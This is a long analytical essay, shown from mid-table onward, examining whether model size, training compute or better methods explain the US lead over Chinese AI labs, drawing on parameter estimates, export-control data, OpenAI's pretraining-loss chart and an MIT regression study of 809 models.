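| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) | Inferred by Li |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 3 | Inferred, cited by scaling01 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 10 | Rumored |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 1.5 | Inferred from Truell's remark |
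| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 3.5 (1.1–11.2) | Inferred by Li |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 | Disclosed |
| Qwen 3.8 | Previewed July 2026 | 2.4 | Disclosed |

If the central estimates are roughly right, the best US models of early 2026 were about as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI then moved to roughly 3 to 5 trillion parameters with GPT-5.5, and Moonshot reached 2.8 trillion three months later. There are no comparable figures for the newest US flagships, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still has 2.8 trillion parameters.

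### Evidence against size

Moonshot's K3 is the best evidence that model size doesn't explain the US lead. It scored about the same as GPT-5.3-Codex on Epoch AI's index, and Li estimates that GPT-5.3 has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Moonshot therefore seems to have needed two and a half times as many parameters to reach the same level five months later. Li's margin of error is wide enough that the two models could be the same size, but size could explain the lag only if GPT-5.3 were considerably larger than K3.

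Having a large model has not been enough to put US companies in the lead either. Grok 4 had about three trillion parameters in July 2025, when the largest Chinese open model had one trillion. But Grok 4 did not set a new high on Epoch AI's index, where the record passed from o3-pro in June to GPT-5 in August. A year later, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects ranked Grok 4.5 below K3.

Capability has also risen much faster than size over time. People usually put the original GPT-4, from 2023, at about 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI never confirmed it. If Truell is right about Opus 4.8, one of the best models of mid-2026 was slightly smaller. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. scaling01 attributes neither this change nor the later takeoff of agents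 to size, and the available figures support him on agents. Li estimates that Opus 4.1 has 0.85 trillion parameters and that Opus 4.5, the model associated with the takeoff, has 0.89 trillion. Anthropic charged a third as much for Opus 4.5 as for Opus 4.1.

Size also seems to help more with some abilities than others. Li compared open models of the same size released at different times. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend heavily on reasoning, rose about two percentage points a month, while scores on Li's own factual questions barely rose. Labs have learned to make models of a given size reason better, but not to make them store many more facts.

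If US models led because they were bigger, their lead should be largest on tests of obscure knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results don't fit that. With reasoning switched on, it answered 46% of the second-hardest tier of Li's factual questions correctly, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 38%. But in CAISI's tests it was well behind Opus 4.6 on porting software, hacking challenges and abstract puzzles. Refusals may have lowered Opus's factual score, but DeepSeek still did badly on the puzzles, which require hardly any factual knowledge. GPT-5.5 could owe some of its lead to size, since it scored about 70% on the same factual tier and also beat DeepSeek on the puzzles.

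Smaller models can also do well at agent work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active ones. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, the model beat GPT-5.6 Terra set to high reasoning and came close to Claude Sonnet 5. It did less well at web browsing.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI has already tried a very large model without reasoning training. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet, though it didn't give a parameter count. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o.

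In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-4.5 solved 37% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. GPT-4.5 led on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with 62.5%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o and 15% for o3-mini. Within two months of the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service.

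GPT-4.5 was much better than GPT-4o, which also had no reasoning training, so its size and the compute behind it did help. It lost to o3-mini in mathematics because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to reason, and that mattered more than the difference in size. These results don't quite show that scaling up models had stopped working, though people often cite them as proof. They don't include a comparison between a large and a small model with the same reasoning training, which would settle the question.

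It does show that a lab can't make up for missing reinforcement learning with parameters alone. But Chinese labs had their own reasoning models by January 2025, so this is of limited help in explaining why they are behind today.

### The argument from 10-trillion-parameter models

In July 2026, scaling01 argued that K3 had caught up only with the previous generation. He wrote that SpaceX, OpenAI and Meta were working on 10-trillion-parameter models and expected Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 to be in that class.

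But K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index about two months after Fable 5.1 came out. Fable 5.1 may be much smaller than 10 trillion parameters, or having more than three times as many parameters may have given it a lead of only about two months on that index. It's also possible that the index doesn't measure the abilities that extra size improves. K3.1 Pro is still far behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in scientific computing, for instance. Nobody outside the labs can say whether size is the reason US models lead without knowing how large these models are.

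Moonshot also made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, without adding parameters. This raised its score by 3.5 points on a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, according to *JFinBench* (2026). The gains on some agent tests were far larger.

### Why size might still matter

The same Japanese test also provides some evidence that larger models do better. Across nine open models, the correlation between total parameters and score was 0.82, so size accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in scores. But nine models is a small sample, and larger models also tend to be newer and to use more compute. There was also at least one clear exception, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that beat three trillion-parameter models, each about twice its size.

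A larger model may also gain more from reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to start from. If a larger pretrained model solves a hard problem once in 50 tries and a smaller one never does, only the larger model can learn from that problem. This is a good reason to expect size and RL to reinforce each other, and GPT-4.5 isn't evidence against it. But K3 didn't obviously benefit in this way. It scored about four points higher on Epoch AI's index than Kimi K2.6, which was released three months earlier with about a third as many parameters. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models usually improve by 13.8 points a year, or a little over three points in three months. Moonshot may have needed the larger model just to keep up that pace, and the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the difference between them.

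Size could also help indirectly, through models that the public never uses. A lab can train a giant model and then use its outputs to train a smaller, cheaper one. scaling01 suspects that Anthropic made Fable 5 from Mythos Preview this way, although *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 as a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. The smaller model is usually less capable, as DeepSeek found when it trained small models on R1's outputs, and Li's results suggest that obscure facts are among the first things it loses. If scaling01 is right about Fable 5, it lost little overall capability, since he puts Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5 at 160, a difference well within the margin of error. In that case, the size of a released US model would understate the size of the model used to train it.

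Finally, very large models need hardware that Chinese labs have trouble getting. Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters at about half a byte each, for a total of roughly 1.4 terabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 0.64 terabytes of fast memory, so K3 needs at least three servers for its parameters alone. A 10-trillion-parameter model would need eight. It would fit easily in one GB300 rack, which has about 21 terabytes, but Chinese labs can't freely buy those. They can spread a model over many servers, but the links between servers are slower than those inside a rack. *Kimi K3* recommends running the model on groups of at least 64 closely connected chips. Lambert reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after the launch, which suggests that it was short of capacity. The same shortage would slow down reinforcement learning, because the model has to write out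 huge numbers of attempts.

### Is size just a sign of compute?

Even if US models are larger, size might not be why they lead. For a given amount of training compute, there is a best combination of active parameters and training text. Under the usual scaling rules, both grow roughly with the square root of compute, so a lab with ten times the compute should use about 3.2 times as many active parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Its models would be larger and better, but a rival that matched their size without the extra compute would have to train on less text and would gain little or nothing.

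Comparing Moonshot's K3 with K2 doesn't separate the effects of model size and training compute either. K3 has 2.7 times as many total parameters and 3.2 times as many active ones, so each training token required about 3.2 times as much computation.

This also limits what we can learn from estimates of total size. Two models with 1.5 trillion parameters each could differ several-fold in how many they use per token, and so in how much compute went into training them. Some outsiders guess that Anthropic's largest models use several hundred billion parameters per token, compared with K3's 104 billion. If they are right, US models are bigger in the sense that matters for compute, even where their total parameter counts are no larger than those of Chinese models.

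A model's total size can matter separately from compute, since Moonshot's small test models improved when it added experts without using more of them for each token. The extra experts mainly require more memory, so a lab with enough chips to train a larger model could still lack the memory to run it. Moonshot's own limit is at least 2.8 trillion parameters, since it has trained and sold access to a model of that size.

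## How much less compute do Chinese labs have, and can better methods make up for it?

The top US labs have roughly ten times as much compute as the smaller Chinese labs, and more like twenty times as much as some of them. With ten times the compute, a lab can train a larger model on more text and still have chips left over for experiments. Better methods make up for part of the shortfall. To close a tenfold gap entirely, Chinese methods would have to be about two years ahead of American ones, and there is little sign that they are ahead at all.

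### How big is the gap?

The best evidence of the compute gap is spending. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's lead was even larger. But MiniMax and Zhipu are fairly small companies. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, run large data centers and surely have more compute, so a factor of ten may overstate the gap for China's richest developers.

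Estimates for individual training runs give a similar ratio, but the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and that OpenAI used about 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The R1 figure is fairly solid because DeepSeek published the base model's active parameter count (37 billion) and number of training tokens (14.8 trillion), from which the 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate", which it reached by assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for post-training.

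Moonshot's K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, no more than R1. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so if Moonshot trained it on as much text as K2, pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP. With twice as much text, it would have taken 2 × 10²⁵, still only half of Epoch AI's guess for o1, which came out a year and a half earlier. K3 is a far better model than o1, so methods improved a great deal in that time, but US labs had the same year and a half to improve theirs.

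OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the training compute of their current flagship models, so outsiders can't tell whether the factor of ten still holds. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically. It also warned that the largest training runs don't always produce the best models, and gave Grok 3 and Grok 4 as likely examples.

### Experiments and customers

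DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 excludes the cost of earlier research and trial runs. Such experiments use most of a lab's compute, so having less compute largely means testing fewer ideas.

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he joked with Moonshot's researchers about how much compute an average OpenAI researcher could have, "say a few thousand H100 equivalent machines", and they were shocked. With 3,000 such chips, one person could repeat all of K2's pretraining in about a month. Lambert's number was a guess, but the reaction suggests that nobody at Moonshot has nearly that much.

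Serving customers also takes chips. Lambert points out that AI use took off later in China, so Chinese labs could put a larger share of their compute into training. Suppose a US lab has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve customers, while a Chinese lab has 10 and uses a fifth. The overall gap is tenfold, but the gap in compute for research and training is 50 to 8, or about sixfold.

This advantage depends on having few customers, and after K3's launch Moonshot may have had more than it could serve. Alibaba seems to have lost the advantage earlier. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that OpenAI was putting huge amounts of compute into next-generation research while his own team used most of its compute just to meet delivery demands.

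### Where the chips come from

The United States has 74% of the world's AI compute, according to a White House report cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China therefore has at most 26%, so the US has at least 2.8 times as much. The gap between individual companies can be much wider, because dozens of Chinese developers share China's total.

US export controls ban the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. Chinese labs can instead buy weaker Nvidia chips when Washington allows it, use smuggled chips, rent computing power abroad or buy from Huawei. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that in 2024 Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, and smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips.

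Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If each were its better model, the 910C, and ran at full speed for a year, together they would perform

400,000 × (7.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁸ operations

That is over 3,000 times what K2's pretraining needed, so China's supply is large compared with a single training run. But no lab gets close to all of it, because many developers share the chips and much of the capacity goes to running models for users. Large clusters of Huawei chips have also historically reached only a small part of their theoretical speed.

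Fewer than half of the chips SMIC makes for Huawei work, compared with about 90% at Taiwan's TSMC on a similar process. Developers also complain that Huawei's software crashes often and is badly documented. ByteDance and Tencent therefore planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training, which can ease the shortage of training compute.

These figures are from July 2025, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. Smuggled and rented chips are harder to count. In July 2026 Lambert was hearing that Chinese labs had "meaningful training compute" from getting around the export controls, though he said outsiders have very little data on this.

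### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, and had never been money. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed twice the compute of the best foreign labs to get the same result, because their architectures and training methods were weaker. They also got less out of their data, which he said doubled the compute they needed again, to four times as much.

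In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The company said it planned to increase pretraining. Its next model, V4 Pro, outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on some of Li's obscure factual questions, as you would expect if the plan worked.

At the January 2026 conference, Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading US companies within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap between US and Chinese AI might be widening.

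The testimony of Liang, Lin and Tang is good evidence that compute was limiting Chinese labs in early 2026. A lab leader who is behind might well prefer to blame chips over his own research, but Liang conceded that Chinese methods were worse, and neither Lin nor Tang had much to gain commercially from saying that China was falling behind. Their testimony came before K3, though, and we can't tell from it how much of the remaining gap more chips would close.

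### How much would better methods have to save?

Researchers often combine compute and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Efficiency here means how much capability a lab gets from each operation, relative to some earlier method. A lab with a tenth of a rival's compute needs ten times the rival's efficiency to match its capability.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold. These estimates don't all measure quite the same thing, but they are close enough for a rough calculation. At those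 rates, a tenfold gain takes between 20 and 27 months, so a Chinese lab's methods would have to be that far ahead to make up for a tenfold shortfall in compute.

Moonshot says K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. But K3 came out a year after K2, and the whole field gains that much in eight to eleven months, so Moonshot seems to have roughly kept pace, perhaps falling slightly behind. US labs also improved their methods that year, so the 2.5-fold gain doesn't show that Moonshot closed a large part of the tenfold compute gap.

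Still, the gap in capability looks smaller than a tenfold gap in effective compute would produce. Suppose that leading labs increase training compute fourfold a year, which is close to the pace of recent years, and efficiency threefold. Their effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and a lab with a tenth as much should be about 11 months behind. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023, which corresponds to a gap in effective compute of about 4.3 times. A four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 2.3 times.

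The rates are only assumptions, and the calculation treats all progress as growth in effective compute. But if it is roughly right, Chinese labs are somehow making up half or more of a tenfold shortfall. They might be using more of their chips for training or copying methods that others discovered. Training on the outputs of US models could also reduce the compute they need several-fold, Epoch AI guesses. Or the gap in final training runs may be smaller than the gap in total spending.

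DeepSeek-R1 is the best example of a lab doing well with less compute. It matched o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months later, with perhaps a tenth of the compute that went into o1. OpenAI's release helped DeepSeek by showing that training a model to reason would work. DeepSeek also benefited from moving quickly on a new technique while every lab was still learning how to use it.

### How K3 saves compute

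Some of K3's savings come from its mixture-of-experts design, which has 56 routed experts for every one in use, compared with 48 in K2. If the trend in Moonshot's earlier small tests continued, that increase would save only about 5% of the compute. Most of the 2.5-fold gain must have come from changes to how the experts work or to the rest of the architecture, the data and the training recipe.

Moonshot also changed K3's attention, the part of the network that lets each token draw on the text before it. In ordinary attention, the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. To process a new token, the model compares it with every stored key and blends the values whose keys match best. A document twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons, and the store of keys and values grows with every token.

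Kimi Delta Attention replaces this growing store with a table of fixed size. Call the table S, the new token's key k and its value v. The update for each token is

S_new = (I − β k kᵀ) · Diag(α) · S_old + β k vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the table unchanged. The numbers in α say how much of each row of the table to keep, so the model can forget some kinds of information faster than others. The term in the first brackets erases what the table held under the key k, and the last term writes the new value there. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how complete the replacement is. If β is 1 and k has length 1, looking up k straight afterwards returns exactly v.

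Each update takes the same amount of work whether the model has read a hundred tokens or a million. But a fixed-size table can hold only so much, and new entries gradually blur old ones. Kimi Linear, the test model in which Moonshot introduced the method in 2025, therefore kept ordinary attention in one layer out of every four. This cut the growing store by about three quarters, and the ordinary attention layers could still look up any earlier token exactly.

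Osmonbekov's article also argues that Chinese labs keep up mainly by using attention methods that need less compute. In it, Brendan Burke, an analyst at Futurum Group, says Chinese labs cut the complexity of the attention calculation "by an order of magnitude" because they were short of chips, while US labs at first just used more compute.

Cutting attention's compute tenfold reduces total training compute by less than that, though, because the rest of the network needs as much as before. If attention accounts for 30% of the compute, the total falls to 73% of what it was, a reduction by a factor of about 1.4. If attention accounts for 90%, as it might with extremely long documents, the total falls to 19%, a factor of more than five. The method should therefore help most with long agent tasks and reinforcement learning that uses them, and less with pretraining on ordinary text.

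Low prices are also weak evidence that a model took little compute to train. Osmonbekov reports an estimate from the measurement company Larridin that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US models. But what customers pay depends on the cost of running a model and the seller's profit margin, so it doesn't show how much compute the lab needed to reach the frontier.

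### Do better methods help Chinese labs more than US ones?

A better method doesn't narrow a tenfold gap if both sides adopt it, and most ideas do spread. Chinese labs publish many of their methods and release their weights, so US labs can easily copy them. Kimi Delta Attention itself grew out of academic work. Lambert traces it to Gated Delta Networks, which were introduced in late 2024 and built on an earlier design called Mamba. He helped build a related design into the American model Olmo Hybrid, and Alibaba's recent Qwen models use another. Nvidia's Nemotron models mix ordinary attention with layers closer to Mamba. Within about a year and a half, large models on both sides were using versions of the idea.

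US labs publish much less, but their methods leak out too. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and a product launch shows competitors what is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. But even a lab that learned every detail on launch day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leaders would keep improving their own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also still spend heavily on experiments, so copying has not spared them the cost of research.

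Some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs, so a lab with more compute can gain more from them than a lab with less, even if both use the same method. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be only 1.1 times as efficient as a conventional one in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

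Patel and Han (2026) found something similar in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. In their runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while six years of better architectures and training algorithms cut it by a factor of 3.7. The second figure is equivalent to a gain in compute efficiency of about 24% a year.

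Patel and Han think architecture research mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or getting too slow. If so, much of this research makes extra compute more valuable rather than replacing it. However, their runs were about 300,000 times smaller than K2's, and they could test only public methods and data. Some designs that save little compute at that size may save a lot in a frontier model.

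A shortage of chips plausibly makes labs more inventive. A lab with little compute to spare has a strong reason to look for savings, and it can take more risks with its architecture because it loses less when a run fails. Lambert thinks Chinese labs are far more capital-efficient, and that this is partly because catching up costs less than finding the next paradigm.

Epoch AI doubts that Chinese labs can invent new methods faster than US labs. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google, which had plenty of compute. US labs can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for cost of living.

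Inventing a method usually doesn't take a frontier lab's compute, though. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically. Chinese labs have thousands of chips, so their shortage would hardly have mattered for most of these ideas.

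But a simple count gives a minor tweak the same weight as a major design change. Among the innovations that took a lot of compute to develop, the amount needed roughly doubled each year, so the latest ideas may be harder for a small lab to develop than the older ones on the list. The catalogue also covers only methods that two labs adopted and described. It leaves out the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and the failed attempts that a lab also has to pay for.

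Barnett's result is a good reason to think that chip shortages won't stop Chinese labs from coming up with better methods, but it doesn't show that those methods will save them ten times as much compute as they save everyone else. Compute may also be becoming more useful for research, because a lab with more chips can run more AI agents on its own research problems. Epoch AI expected in April that this could widen the capability gap within a few years even if the compute gap stayed the same.

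### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence about the quality of its pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) shows how well OpenAI's base models, which have only been pretrained, predict text they have not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to use the measure for shared safety standards, but it is also relevant to where the US lead comes from.

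The measure is called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. At each position in a text, you look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm and average the results:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gave a loss (lower is better) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Those losses mean that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

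Nearly all of the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-4 came in 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

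The chart gives dates but not training compute, as Raschka notes with regret, so it can't show whether OpenAI's growing supply of chips caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new base model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used chips it couldn't put to good use before. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but it fits the timing well. If so, the acceleration was partly a one-time catch-up and partly a result of having a lot of compute.

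There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample of its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into tokens. It also mentions Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts this.

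The chart includes no Chinese models, so it doesn't show how far behind Chinese pretraining is. Outsiders can't add them because the test code is private. They also can't compare OpenAI's numbers with a loss that a Chinese lab reports on different text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes Anthropic's own loss curve, but even that curve isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

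Using the same text for every model would solve only part of the problem, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 240. The second has a lower loss per token but is worse at predicting the passage. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the passage would make the comparison fair. Anyone could do this for Chinese base models with downloadable weights, but only the US labs could do it for their own models.

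OpenAI's chart helps explain how Chinese labs stayed so close through 2025 with so much less compute. OpenAI's main models hardly improved on this measure for almost three years, so the level that Chinese pretraining had to match barely changed. OpenAI could have done better by spending more, since the very large and expensive GPT-4.5 already had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. The explanation fits Anthropic less well, because its models' loss kept falling before 2026, according to Techkoll.

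OpenAI's models also became much more capable with little change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise found that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal and barely changed the loss. A Chinese lab could therefore match a US lab's pretraining and still have a far less capable model, or be well behind in pretraining and make up some of the difference in later training.

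If compute is behind the acceleration in 2026, Chinese labs should have more trouble keeping up from now on, because they can't copy a larger supply of chips. Mowshowitz's view in July that K3 was further behind in pretraining than in post-training fits this. But neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index rose faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, which can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The faster progress in OpenAI's pretraining had also not yet put Chinese models further behind on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, where K3.1 Pro's lag in early December was almost the same as K3's in July.

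## How much of the difference in scores does training compute explain?

Training compute explains most of the improvement in the best models between 2023 and early 2025, but less than half of the variation among all models released in those years. It also didn't keep Meta, xAI and Google ahead of Moonshot, which outranked all three in July 2026 with far fewer resources.

The main statistical evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 MIT paper by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson. They asked whether leading developers have techniques that others lack or simply use more compute. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics.

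### How the study works

A score can't exceed 100%, so extra compute can't keep adding the same number of percentage points. The study therefore uses log-odds. If a model gets a fraction y of the questions right, after a correction for guessing, its odds are y / (1 − y), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The researchers fitted one equation to all the models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

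Here a is a constant, C is training compute calculated with the 6ND rule, and b is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute. The period term covers methods the whole field learned over time, and has one value for each of three periods of nine to twelve months. The developer term is a fixed bonus or penalty for each major company, which the study calls "secret sauce". The model term covers whatever the other terms don't explain, such as the effect of an unusually successful fine-tuning run.

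The estimate of b is 0.79. A model that scores 60% has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79 to 1.20, which means odds of about 3.3 and a score of about 77%. The same increase in compute raises a score of 90% to about 95%.

Dividing any other term by b converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(term / b)

The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, so a developer in late 2024 needed about 7.5 times less compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) than one in early 2023 to get the same score. That is an efficiency gain of roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold yearly gain that other researchers have estimated.

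### Frontier progress and differences between models

The study's main finding is that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The researchers got this figure by breaking down the scores of the best models in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B (which scored 30%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (which scored 85%). Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

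The gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 is easier to interpret than these shares. It was 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer term 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The negative model term means that GPT-4.5 performed less well for its compute, relative to what is typical for OpenAI, than Llama 2 did relative to what is typical for Meta.

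Mertens and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much of the variation in scores each term explains. This method adds the terms to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from ten major developers. Depending on the sample, differences between developers explained 14 to 34%, shared progress explained 3 to 10%, and 32 to 47% was specific to individual models.

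These results are compatible. Frontier training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which far exceeds any difference in how efficiently developers use compute. Most pairs of models are much closer in compute, so efficiency matters more when comparing them, and it varies a lot. The study estimates that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark the spread is 186-fold, perhaps because some developers focused their training on mathematics.

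A 41-fold spread in efficiency is large compared with a tenfold gap in compute. Suppose two labs are equally efficient on average, but one uses ten times as much compute. If the efficiency of individual models follows a bell curve with the spread the study found, the model from the lab with less compute would still score higher about 13% of the time. The figure for flagship models is probably lower, because the study's spread includes small and specialized models and labs take more care over their flagships.

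### Applying the study to US and Chinese labs

The 80 to 90% figure applies to the rise of the frontier over a period when compute grew 5,000-fold. It doesn't mean that compute accounts for the same share of the US lead, because the compute gap between US and Chinese labs is closer to tenfold. Extra compute also seems to raise scores less for the models relevant here, the larger half of those from major developers. Among them, b is only 0.47, so ten times the compute takes a score from 60% to about 71%.

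The developer terms look more useful because they compare companies after adjusting for compute. This table shows them as efficiency relative to OpenAI, first for the full sample and then for the 61 larger models from major developers.

| Developer | Country | All models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | US | 5.8 | 0.31 |
| 01.AI | China | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| xAI | US | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI | US | 1 | 1 |
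| Anthropic | US | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Google | US | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Meta | US | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Among larger models, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rank above every Chinese developer in estimated efficiency, but DeepSeek is level with Google, and Alibaba with Meta. These rankings are weak evidence because the estimates are very unstable. Microsoft's estimate goes from nearly six times OpenAI's efficiency to less than a third of it. OpenAI's own efficiency could be anywhere from a fifth of a small developer's to several hundred times as high, given the margin of error. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models.

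Some of the compute figures are doubtful too. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that comes to between 1 × 10²⁶ and 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or at most about a seventh of the study's figure. The study's main finding would still mostly hold, because with these lower figures and the same b, compute would account for 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 gain in log-odds.

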